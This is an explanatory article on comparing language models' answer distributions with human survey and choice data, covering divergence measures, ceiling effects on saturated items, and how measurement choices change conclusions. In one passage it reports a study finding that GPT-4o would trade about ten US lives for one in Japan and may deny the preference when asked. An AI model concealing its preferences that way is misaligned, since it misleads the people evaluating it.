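# Ceiling effects and near-zero divergence in comparing language models with human preferences

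## How is a model's deviation from human preferences measured?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. People ask these models questions that have no single correct answer, and some researchers use them in place of survey respondents. In both cases, it matters how closely a model's preferences match those of people. Researchers usually measure this by giving both the same multiple-choice questions, calculating the share of each side's answers that goes to each option, and computing a divergence, a number that is zero when the shares are identical and grows as they differ. Many researchers treat a small divergence as a sign of alignment, meaning only agreement with human preferences.

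One such item, taken from a cross-national survey, asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put it to an assistant model built at the AI company Anthropic. In the survey, 41.2% of respondents in the United States chose the strong economy, as did 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08% in Russia. The model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%, about 40 percentage points below the American share and about 82 below the Russian share.

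If $n$ people answer an item and $n_i$ of them pick option $i$, that option's share is $n_i/n$, and the shares of all the options make up the population's choice distribution. Because surveys reach some groups more easily than others, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, summed the pollster's respondent weights for each option. They set refusals aside and compared the refusal rates of people and models separately. A choice distribution does not show who chose each option, and a country split between two firm camps can produce the same shares as a country of people who waver.

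### How evaluators obtain the model's distribution

A model has no population of respondents to count, so early work typically used its token probabilities instead. The evaluator writes a prompt that contains the item and its lettered options and ends just before the answer letter, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The evaluator keeps only the probabilities of A, B and C and rescales them to sum to 1. If the letters have probabilities of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18, dividing each by their total of 0.90 gives a choice distribution of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

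The letters that label the answer options can distort the result. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly demographic survey, the American Community Survey, to 43 models and found a substantial bias towards the letter A in all of them. When they corrected for this by presenting the options in different orders and averaging, the answers of base models, which have had no training beyond text prediction, were close to evenly split among the options. Some providers also return only the most probable tokens, as Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation*, so an unlikely option may have no recorded probability. A model may also open its reply with "My answer is" before it produces any letter.

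Evaluators can instead have the model choose many times and count its choices as they would count people's. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Averages*, using a 2010 Korean consumer experiment on instant noodle purchases. They prompted each model repeatedly, with demographic profiles that followed the make-up of the human sample, and pooled the answers. The pooled answers vary because the profiles differ and because the model's output is random, to a degree the evaluator controls through a setting called temperature. At low temperature, the model gives its most probable answer nearly every time. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested a variant that requires fewer calls to the model, asking for thirty sampled answers in one reply, as a string of letters.

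Researchers can also ask a model to state percentages directly. In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) instructed models to answer as a group of people with given characteristics and to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each option, in whole numbers adding up to 100. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods over 32 million simulated responses from ten open-weight models and found that stated percentages consistently matched the distributions of human subgroups best.

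Meister and colleagues found that a model's measured deviation depends greatly on how the evaluator obtains its answers. They used total variation distance (defined below; lower is closer), averaged over several human groups and datasets. GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out thirty answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read its token probabilities. A uniform responder, which gives every option the same probability, scored 0.363, so GPT-4 looked clearly better or clearly worse than random answering depending on the method. In a simpler test, the researchers gave models the bias of a coin and asked for a simulated flip. The token probabilities were far from the bias in the prompt, while the strings of thirty flips and the stated percentages were much closer to it.

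The methods measure different things, so this does not settle which one is right. Stated percentages are the model's estimates of what people prefer. A model could correctly report that 83% of Russians put the economy first and still choose democracy whenever someone asks for its own answer. Low divergence on stated percentages is therefore evidence that the model has accurate information about human preferences, which a survey simulator needs, but only weak evidence about the preferences that will shape its advice. Token probabilities and repeated samples measure the model's own choices more directly, though only in the artificial setting of a multiple-choice form. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that survey designers did not write these questions for language models and that their validity for this use is limited.

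Measuring different models with different methods also makes them harder to compare. Hu and colleagues used token probabilities for base models and stated percentages for instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests. They had checked that stated percentages suited the instruction-tuned models better, but comparing the two kinds of model in their benchmark still partly means comparing the two methods.

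Stated percentages also vary from one reply to the next. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) had models distribute probability over 300 US airports as travel destinations. They judged this set too large for using token probabilities or repeated single choices. For a traveller leaving from Indianapolis, Llama-3.3-70B named 19 destinations in a single reply and 32 across twenty replies. The most probable destinations settled early, and most of the remaining variation was among improbable ones.

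### Where the human choices come from

Most of the data comes from opinion surveys. Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation. It contains 1,498 questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups. Durmus and colleagues took the 2,556 questions in their GlobalOpinionQA dataset from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey.

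Some datasets record decisions. SimBench combines 20 sources, including moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a train towards fewer victims, and choices between risky gambles. Hu and colleagues found that models matched people better on opinions and self-descriptions than on such decisions, so a good score on a survey may not carry over to choices.

Chatbot developers rely heavily on pairwise ratings, in which people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. When several people rate the same pair, the share who prefer the first answer gives a choice distribution with two options. If only one person rates each pair, evaluators instead count how often the model and the person agree.

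The number of people whose responses make up a distribution varies enormously. The census file that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used covers about 3.2 million people. SimBench accepts groups of as few as ten raters from DICES, a dataset of safety judgements about conversations with AI systems.

### The main divergences

Suppose an item has three ordered options, "very important", "somewhat important" and "not important". People choose them in shares $p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$, and a model chooses them in shares $q = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. These figures are invented.

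Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

Here it is ½(0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.10, which means one answer in ten would have to change for the two distributions to match.

Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) uses ratios of shares in place of differences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

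The terms are 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.109, then 0, then 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.069, which add up to about 0.040 nats. Natural logarithms give KL in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; one bit is about 0.693 nats. KL is the average penalty, in log-probability, for predicting people's answers with the model's shares instead of their own. It depends on the order of the two distributions, so putting the model first, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do, gives 0.047 nats for the same example. KL is infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to an option that the first one includes.

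Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes the asymmetry by comparing both distributions with their midpoint $m=\tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The midpoint is (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). The human distribution diverges from it by 0.0117 nats and the model's by 0.0099, so the JSD, the average of the two, is about 0.011 nats, or 0.016 bits. The square root of the JSD, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, is a metric in the mathematical sense, so the direct distance between two distributions never exceeds the distance by way of a third.

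Wasserstein distance takes account of the order of the options. It is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other, where movement means the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of steps each one travels. For options one step apart it equals the sum of the gaps between the cumulative shares:

$$W_1(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left|\sum_{i\le k}p_i-\sum_{i\le k}q_i\right|$$

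The cumulative shares are 0.6 and 0.9 for people and 0.5 and 0.8 for the model, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 steps. This is equivalent to moving a tenth of the answers two steps, from "very important" to "not important". If they were moved only one step, to "somewhat important", the Wasserstein distance would be 0.1 and the TVD would still be 0.10.

| Measure | Value in the example | Largest possible value |
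|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance | 0.10 | 1 |
| KL, people first | 0.040 nats | none |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.011 nats (0.016 bits) | 0.693 nats (1 bit) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.104 from nats (0.125 from bits) | 0.833 from nats (1 from bits) |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.2 steps | 2 steps |

The two Jensen-Shannon rows are easy to confuse because authors abbreviate both as JSD. *CultureBank* (2024), which reuses GlobalOpinionQA, defines JSD with the square root. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) defines it without the square root. In this example, the base-2 value is eight times larger with the square root (0.125) than without it (0.016). Readers need to know which quantity and logarithm base a paper uses before calling a "JSD of 0.02" small.

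### How the comparison became common practice

Researchers compared distributions in this way before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 human labels for each example in a language-understanding task and measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between those labels and the outputs of neural networks. In March 2023, Santurkar and colleagues extended the approach to public opinion with OpinionQA. They chose the Wasserstein distance because survey options usually have an order. If everyone answers "a great deal", the Wasserstein distance places a model that always answers "a fair amount" nearer to them than one that always answers "not at all", while total variation distance (TVD) assigns both models the same distance. GlobalOpinionQA, released in June 2023, used one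 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance as its similarity score, and Meister and colleagues adopted TVD in 2024.

No single measure has since become standard. Ahnert and colleagues use TVD for unordered options and Wasserstein distance for ordered ones, and Moon and colleagues make a similar split between JSD and Wasserstein distance. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which covers public opinion in Asia, reports both JSD and the Hellinger distance, a related measure based on the square roots of the shares. Results may not be comparable even when studies use the same dataset and formula. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) applies the base-2 Jensen-Shannon distance to selected GlobalOpinionQA items and cautions that its results cannot be compared with other evaluations on that dataset because item selection and output construction differ.

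### Floors, ceilings and values near zero

In psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, a ceiling effect occurs when many scores gather at or near the top of a scale, so that people who differ receive the same or nearly the same result. If half a class gets full marks on an easy arithmetic test, the teacher cannot tell which of those pupils is best. A floor effect is the same problem at the bottom of the scale, as when almost every small child gets the lowest score on a test designed for adults. Either effect reduces the spread of the data, which can hide a real difference between two groups.

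With preference items, information can be lost in the choice shares or in the score that an evaluator computes from them. Once 98% of people pick an option, even a much stronger preference for it can raise its share by at most two percentage points. For the score, researchers often convert a divergence into a measure of agreement, for instance by dividing it by its maximum and subtracting the result from one. The highest agreement then corresponds to the lowest divergence, and "ceiling effect" here refers to both. A score at this limit is not in itself an error, since a model that matched people perfectly would also reach it, but the evaluator can't use it to tell perfect matches from imperfect ones.

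A near-zero divergence may reflect real agreement, but it has four other possible explanations. First, the item may be saturated, with almost all respondents choosing the same option, so any model that picks the obvious answer will have a low divergence. In the noodle experiment, about 95% of people said they would buy, and four models that answered "buy" under every promotion had a mean JSD of only 0.025. Moon and colleagues attribute the small values on this item to its limited range. Second, people may be evenly split, in which case a model that answers at random matches them without favouring any option. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models consistently appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to uniform. Third, the measure, or an average over many items, may be insensitive. A model with a TVD of 0.40 on one item has a mean TVD of only 0.04 if it matches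 people exactly on nine others. Fourth, there may be too little data to reveal a difference, since twenty answers from each side cannot reliably distinguish a share of 60% from one of 50%.

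## What does a near-zero divergence show when almost everyone picks the same option?

When nearly all people choose one option and a model does too, a small divergence shows that the model gives the common answer about as often as people do. It shows little about how strongly the model favours that answer, or why. Once the share choosing an option is close to 100%, even a much stronger preference can barely raise it.

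### How strength of preference becomes a share

Economists and psychologists usually describe this step with a random utility model. Each option has a fixed value to the respondent, plus a random amount, called noise, that differs from one choice to the next. The respondent takes whichever option has the higher total. The difference between the two fixed values is the latent preference gap, $g$, which nobody observes directly. If the difference between the two noise terms follows a logistic distribution, the probability of choosing option A is

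$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

This is the logistic choice model. Applied to pairs of items that each have a score, it is known as the Bradley-Terry model, the starting point for Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. A gap of 0 gives a share of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73.1%, a gap of 2 gives 88.1% and a gap of 4 gives 98.2%. Each further unit adds less, and the slope of the curve shows how much less. Writing $p$ for $P(A)$,

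$$\frac{dp}{dg}=p(1-p)$$

At a share of 50% the slope is 0.25, so widening the gap by 0.1 raises the share by about 2.5 percentage points. At 95.3% the slope is 0.045, and at 99.97% it is about 0.0003. The econometrics lecture slides *Logit Model* likewise describe marginal effects as largest at a probability of 0.5 and small near 0 or 1.

The flattening does not depend on the logistic form. In the older Thurstone model the noise follows a normal distribution. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted this version to the choices of language models:

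$$P(A)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{s}\right),\qquad s^2=\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average values of the two outcomes, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of their noise, $s$ is the standard deviation of the combined noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of $2s$ between the averages gives a share of 97.7%, $3s$ gives 99.87% and $4s$ gives 99.997%, so this curve flattens even sooner.

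Two invented comparisons show what this does to a divergence.

| | People | Model | Difference in $g$ | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated item | $g=3$, 95.3% choose A | $g=8$, 99.97% choose A | 5 | 0.047 |
| Evenly split item | $g=0$, 50% choose A | $g=0.5$, 62.2% choose A | 0.5 | 0.122 |

The saturated item has a latent difference ten times larger than the other item's, but a total variation distance (TVD) less than half as large. An evaluator who sorted items by TVD would conclude that the model is closest to people on the item where its preference is furthest from theirs. KL divergence with the human distribution as the first argument ranks the two items in the opposite order.

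The TVD on the saturated item could not rise above 0.047, no matter how much stronger the model's preference became. The human share in the Korean noodle experiment corresponds to a gap of about 2.9, so that item was almost as saturated.

In principle, an evaluator can undo the flattening by converting shares back into gaps with $g=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, but this requires enough samples to count very rare answers. A model with a gap of 8 picks the less likely option about once in 3,000 answers, and one with a gap of 10 about once in 22,000. A few hundred samples from either model will usually all be the same, and the formula then gives infinity for both.

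### What identical choices can hide

A difference in preference strength matters even when both sides choose the same option, because strength determines whether they still choose it once it has a drawback. Suppose option A acquires a drawback worth 4 units to everyone. The people's gap falls from 3 to −1 and the model's from 8 to 4. Now 26.9% of people choose A, while the model chooses it in 98.2% of its answers, a TVD of 0.71. The underlying preferences are the same as before, but there was almost no sign of this difference in the original item.

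The same problem arises when measuring the rate at which a respondent would exchange one good for another. Suppose one respondent values lives in two countries equally, while another would give up ten lives in the first country for one in the second. Each chooses between saving $N$ lives in the first country and one life in the second. If value rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, the form that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, and the units are chosen to keep the formula simple, the respondents pick the larger group with probabilities $N/(N+1)$ and $N/(N+10)$. These probabilities differ clearly only when $N$ is near the range between the two exchange rates, 1 to 10. They are 83.3% and 33.3% for five lives against one, but 99.9% and 99.0% for 1,000 lives against one.

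The ten-to-one rate comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who work mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit. They estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and they add that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that high-level findings from that work do not replicate when a model may also answer that it is indifferent. Whether or not the estimate is right, a question about 1,000 lives against one could not show whether a model has this preference, because a model that traded ten lives for one would still choose to save the 1,000.

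People and models can also reach the same verdict for different reasons, which an evaluator who compares only verdicts would miss. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit advice forum, with 51,776 human judgements of whether the behaviour was acceptable. They asked each model for as many judgements per dilemma as people had given, each with a written reason. Where people largely agreed, the share of judgements calling the behaviour acceptable was similar for models and people, but the reasons still differed. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in the reasons into 60 types, and the ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Human reasons were more varied at every level of agreement, although the difference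 was larger on divisive dilemmas. Some of this difference is expected, because the human reasons came from about 32 different people per dilemma and each model's came from one system.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) offers weaker evidence for a similar conclusion. It compares human and model rubrics, which list the points that matter in a case. Points found only in the human rubrics more often concerned consequences, harm or benefit, while those found only in the model rubrics more often concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. The comparison used 100 cases where human-only points were most concentrated and did not match cases by verdict, so it cannot show how often humans and models have different reasons when they give the same answer.

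Finally, a model may have learned an answer that goes with a familiar wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tests this with 30 moral scenarios, each rewritten so that the words stay similar but the meaning changes. On a scale where higher ratings mean more approval, people gave an average of 2.56 to someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves, and GPT-4o-mini gave 3.7. When the person instead paid off debts before buying food for their children, the human average fell to −0.32, while the model's rating rose slightly to 3.81. People and the model had both approved of the original behaviour, so the direction of their answers did not reveal the problem. This example covers only one item and a small model from 2024. A newer model might well respond to the change in meaning, but the original item alone would not show whether it did.

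### How far can the latent reading go?

The size of $g$ can be inferred from choices only relative to the respondent's noise, although all of these calculations treat it as having a definite size. The general logit formula multiplies every value by a scale parameter, which is larger when there is less noise. Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that the data identify only the product of that scale and the values. Every option becomes equally likely when the noise is enormous, while a respondent with no noise always takes the best option, however small its advantage.

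For a language model, the evaluator controls part of this scale by setting the sampling temperature, which divides the differences between the model's scores for possible next tokens. A model whose scores for "A" and "B" differ by 4 chooses A 98.2% of the time at temperature 1 and 99.97% at temperature 0.5. The measured gap doubles from 4 to 8, although the model is unchanged. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a logit model to answers sampled at temperature zero across many different dilemmas, so the noise represents differences between dilemmas that the formula leaves out. A gap estimated this way has a different unit from one estimated by repeating a single question.

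The noise in people's choices may come from one person wavering or from differences between people with firm views. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) note in *Time Will Tell* that economists use random utility models in both cases, and that the fitted values describe one person's preferences in the first case and a population average in the second. Comparing a gap of 8 for the model with a gap of 3 for people therefore assumes that the model's noise is comparable to theirs.

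Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also argue that, without assumptions about the noise, even a share above 50% does not prove that a person values A more, because the noise could be lopsided. They show that response times can help, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. If the noise is symmetric, preferences can be ranked by strength using the response time at percentile $(1-p)/p$ among those who chose the option, where $p$ is the option's share. For a share of 95.3%, this is roughly the fifth percentile. Researchers could recover some information about the strength of people's preferences on a saturated item if they had timed the answers.

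Researchers also disagree about whether models have stable latent preferences at all. Mazeika and colleagues argue that large ones do. They had 23 models make forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and presented each pair in both orders. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. A single set of fitted values also predicted choices better for larger models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average.

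A further experiment tested whether these preferences affect the models' work on other tasks. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and was told that a win would fund an outcome it had ranked either high or low. Blind language-model judges preferred work done for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt instead urged the model to make an effort, its work won 76.8% of the time, so the judges could detect better work. A fitted gap may therefore describe how a model answers choice questions without describing a goal it pursues in other tasks.

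Chawla and colleagues doubt that there is one set of preferences to fit. They put repeated pairwise choices to seven open-weight models in four areas and tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a model chooses A over B and B over C at least half the time each, it chooses A over C at least as often as the larger of those two shares. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than a single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise could explain, and they remained when the researchers held the wording and order of options fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, for example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. The researchers suggest that a model's answers mix several orderings, each consistent in itself. They acknowledge that correlated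 noise could produce a similar pattern and that they have no independent confirmation of the orderings they infer.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a model chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 70%. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity without forming a cycle. They are compatible with the Thurstone model of Mazeika and colleagues, which lets each outcome have its own amount of noise but rules out cycles like the one in the car example. The models that Chawla and colleagues tested were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues found cycles to be more common in less capable models. The evidence fits the view that larger models answer forced choices fairly coherently, but whether a single ordering best describes those choices remains open.

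Coherent answers may still depend on the format of the question. Khan and colleagues gave five leading models from 2024 and early 2025 a set of 180 opinion questions, and either reversed the order of the options or asked for the option's text instead of its number. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions that token probabilities must meet to be interpreted as preferences. One is that if labels A and B stand for the same alternative, each should receive half the probability. If a model fails this test, its bias towards a label becomes part of the measured gap. Saturation hides this bias too, because a bias of 0.5 in log-odds moves an evenly split answer from 50% to 62.2%, but a saturated one only from 95.3% to 97.1%.

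The numbers 3 and 8 are therefore an illustration. The main conclusion requires much weaker assumptions. Whatever produces the answers, a share of 95.3% can rise by less than five points, and respondents who agree on that item may disagree when the costs or the wording change.

### The case for consensus items

Many evaluators deliberately include saturated items, for good reason. Some questions have an answer that almost everyone accepts because it follows from a clear norm. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses the MoralChoice dataset, which contains 687 scenarios of this kind, including a choice between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. A separate set of 680 scenarios covers cases where both actions break some moral rule, such as whether to respect a relative's wish for assisted suicide. A model that disagrees with the majority about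 assisted suicide may be siding with a large and reasonable minority, which can't be said of a model that often ignores the hit-and-run victim.

Saturated items are also very good at detecting this kind of failure, because the flattening hides only preferences stronger than people's. If people have a gap of 3 and the model has a gap of −2, the latent difference is 5, as in the saturated example above, but the TVD is 0.83 instead of 0.047. The human share can also be estimated more precisely on these items. With 100 respondents, its standard error is about 2 percentage points at a share of 95.3%, compared with 5 points at 50%. Detecting the failure doesn't require a theory of latent preferences, since the evaluator only needs to know which option the model picks.

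For some safety behaviour, saturation is the goal. A developer wants a model to refuse every request for help making a nerve agent. An item testing this doesn't need to measure how strongly the model prefers refusing, so there is no reason to look for a version that the model refuses half the time just to get a more sensitive scale.

This is a convincing defence of the items, but not of using divergence to score them. Suppose one model has a gap of 8 in favour of refusing and another has a gap of 12. Their refusal rates differ by only about 0.0003, but over a million such requests, the first would comply about 335 times and the second about 6 times. A developer should care about that difference, and a count of failures shows it far better than a distance from human choices does.

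A pass also covers only the situations tested. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models about general principles, such as whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about jobs, and then gave them concrete cases, such as choosing "she" or "he" for a nurse or an engineer. Across their prompts, the probability of following the stated principle changed by 0.37 on average for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These averages are only a rough guide because some of the published figures are inconsistent. One item, for example, has a change of 0.312 and a KL divergence of zero, which is impossible for a single pair of distributions. Still, asking whether a model agrees with a principle that few would dispute is a poor substitute for testing how it applies that principle.

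An item on which almost everyone picks the same option is very useful as a pass-fail check, but it is a poor measure of how far the model's preferences are from people's. For a pass-fail check, the evaluator can decide in advance which answer counts as a failure and how many failures to tolerate, given the harm each would do, then report the count. For measuring distance, if the model also picks the popular option nearly every time, its gap between the options is at least roughly as large as people's, but the result doesn't limit how much larger it could be.

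## Which divergence measures hide differences, and which exaggerate them?

Total variation distance (TVD) hides differences over options that few people choose, because it measures only the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) depends on ratios of shares and can exaggerate the same differences, sometimes without limit. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) also depends on ratios but has a maximum. The ranking of two items, or two models, can therefore reverse when an evaluator switches measures.

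### How each measure weights rare options

Take again the saturated item, on which 95.3% of people and 99.97% of the model's answers choose option A, and the evenly split item, where the shares are 50% and 62.2%. The assumed latent difference between people and model was ten times larger on the saturated item. The table below also includes the chi-square divergence, which squares each difference in share and divides it by one side's share. With people's shares $p$ in the denominator and the model's shares $q$, it is

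$$\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i\frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

| Measure | Saturated item | Evenly split item | Larger on |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVD | 0.047 | 0.122 | split item |
| KL, people first | 0.189 nats | 0.031 nats | saturated item |
| KL, model first | 0.047 nats | 0.030 nats | saturated item |
| JSD | 0.016 nats | 0.008 nats | saturated item |
| Chi-square, divided by people's shares | 0.049 | 0.060 | split item |
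| Chi-square, divided by the model's shares | 6.6 | 0.064 | saturated item |

These values come from the unrounded shares. On the saturated item, 4.7% of people choose option B and the model chooses it in 0.034% of its answers, 141 times less often. TVD reflects only the 4.7-point difference. In KL with people first, option B contributes 0.0474 × ln 141, or about 0.235 nats, and option A subtracts 0.046. On the split item, the shares differ by more percentage points, but the largest ratio is only about 1.3.

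When two distributions are close, both measures are approximately a sum of squared differences, each divided by the share:

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\sum_i\frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i},\qquad \mathrm{JSD}\approx\tfrac18\sum_i\frac{(q_i-p_i)^2}{p_i}$$

A move from 50% to 51% and a move from 98% to 99% both have a TVD of 0.01. KL is 0.0002 nats for the first move and 0.0039 for the second, about twenty times as large.

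KL does not solve the problem of saturation. If people and model differ by half a unit of latent preference, KL is 0.031 nats when people are evenly split and 0.005 when people's gap is 3. TVD falls from 0.122 to 0.018, so both measures lose about five-sixths of their value. KL was large on the saturated item because the latent difference there was 5 units and KL has no maximum when the human distribution comes first. If the model's gap on that item grows from 8 to 12, KL doubles to 0.378 nats, while TVD stays at 0.047 and JSD rises only from 0.0158 to 0.0167. An evaluator could detect that growth in KL only by counting very rare answers.

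*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* warns that reversing the order of the two distributions could change the conclusion about how well a model represents people. For example, suppose people choose A 90% of the time and B 10%, while one model splits 99% to 1% and another 75% to 25%. With people first, KL is 0.144 nats for the 99% model and 0.072 for the 75% model. With the model first, the values are 0.071 and 0.092, so the 99% model is now closer. KL with people first rises most when a model neglects an answer that people give, and KL with the model first rises most when a model gives an answer that people avoid. Evaluators should choose the order according to which error matters more.

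### Options the model never picks

Suppose people choose two options in shares of 0.95 and 0.05, and a model picks the common one in every sampled answer. KL divergence with the people's shares first is infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by smoothing, which means adding a small constant to the shares so that none is zero. KL is about 0.15 nats with a constant of 0.001 and about 0.49 with 0.000001. Each tenfold reduction in the constant adds 0.05 × ln 10, or about 0.115 nats, although neither the people nor the model has changed.

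Published conventions differ by more than this. Gu and colleagues add 0.001 to the denominator and use base-10 logarithms. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) adds 0.00000001 to both distributions and uses base-2 logarithms. The pair above has a KL of 0.063 under the first convention and 1.04 under the second. A reader who saw only those two numbers might well call one model aligned and the other badly misaligned.

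A constant tied to the sample size is easier to defend. Adding one imaginary answer to each option gives a KL of 0.04 nats after 100 identical answers and 0.15 after 1,000, so the value rises with the evidence that the model avoids the unchosen option.

Many researchers choose a measure other than KL. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a benchmark of how well models know population statistics, uses the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the TVD, to avoid sensitivity to improbable events and to options that appear in only one of the two distributions. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* uses the Jensen-Shannon distance as its primary measure because it is symmetric and has a maximum, with KL as a supplement.

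Cross-entropy, a common training objective for language models, equals KL plus the entropy of the human distribution, so a perfect match does not score zero. Matching an evenly split item exactly gives 0.69 nats, while a model that picks an option 80% of the time when 95% of people choose it gets a better score of 0.29. Leonardelli (2024), in *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements*, reports that cross-entropy can give paradoxical results and that simple distances behave more intuitively on two-option items. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition in predicting how annotators disagree. Earlier editions used cross-entropy, but the organisers replaced it with the sum of absolute differences for two datasets and Wasserstein distance for those with ordered scales.

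### Distributions with no answers in common

TVD and JSD reach their maximum whenever two distributions do not overlap, which is 1 for TVD and ln 2 (0.693 nats) for JSD. On a five-point scale, unanimous answers one step apart therefore score the same as unanimous answers at opposite ends, even though their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 4 steps.

*AcuityBench* (2026) tests how models judge the urgency of medical cases on four ordered levels. It reports Wasserstein distance, which runs from 0 to 3 on this scale, alongside Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), because JSD cannot distinguish a judgement one level too low from one three levels too low.

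On a two-option item, however, Wasserstein distance is equivalent to the sum of absolute differences, as *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) notes, so it is just as insensitive as TVD when nearly everyone agrees. Wasserstein distance also requires answer options that have a real order. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Santurkar and colleagues treated every OpinionQA question as ordered. The 2026 paper reports Wasserstein distance, Jensen-Shannon distance and an equally weighted combination of the two. Readers need the separate values to see whether a model chose different options or merely options further along the scale.

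### What averages and similarity scores conceal

Evaluators rarely publish a divergence for every item. If 90 items have a TVD of 0.01 and 10 have a TVD of 0.60, the mean is 0.069, the same as for a model with a TVD of 0.069 on every item. The median, 0.01, is even less helpful. Reporting the 95th percentile, which is 0.60, or the share of items above a stated limit would reveal the large disagreements.

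A mean or total of KL values can fail in the opposite way: a few items can supply almost all of it, so it may not represent most items. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) studies which numbers models pick when any number would do. In one analysis, the researchers set an internal quantity of the model to zero and summed the KL between the model's choices before and after the change, over twelve prompts. For numbers from 1 to 30, two prompts supplied 98.2% of the total, while for numbers from 1 to 40, the two largest supplied 30.3%.

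A low JSD can also hide disagreement within a single item that has many options. Suppose a model matches people exactly on the popular options, which hold 90% of the answers, but shares none of their choices among the rest. JSD is then 0.069 nats, a tenth of its maximum. In their study of airport preferences, Huang and colleagues also computed JSD separately for the five most probable destinations and for the remainder, rescaling each part to sum to 1. In the example, this would give a JSD of zero for the popular options and 0.693 nats for the others.

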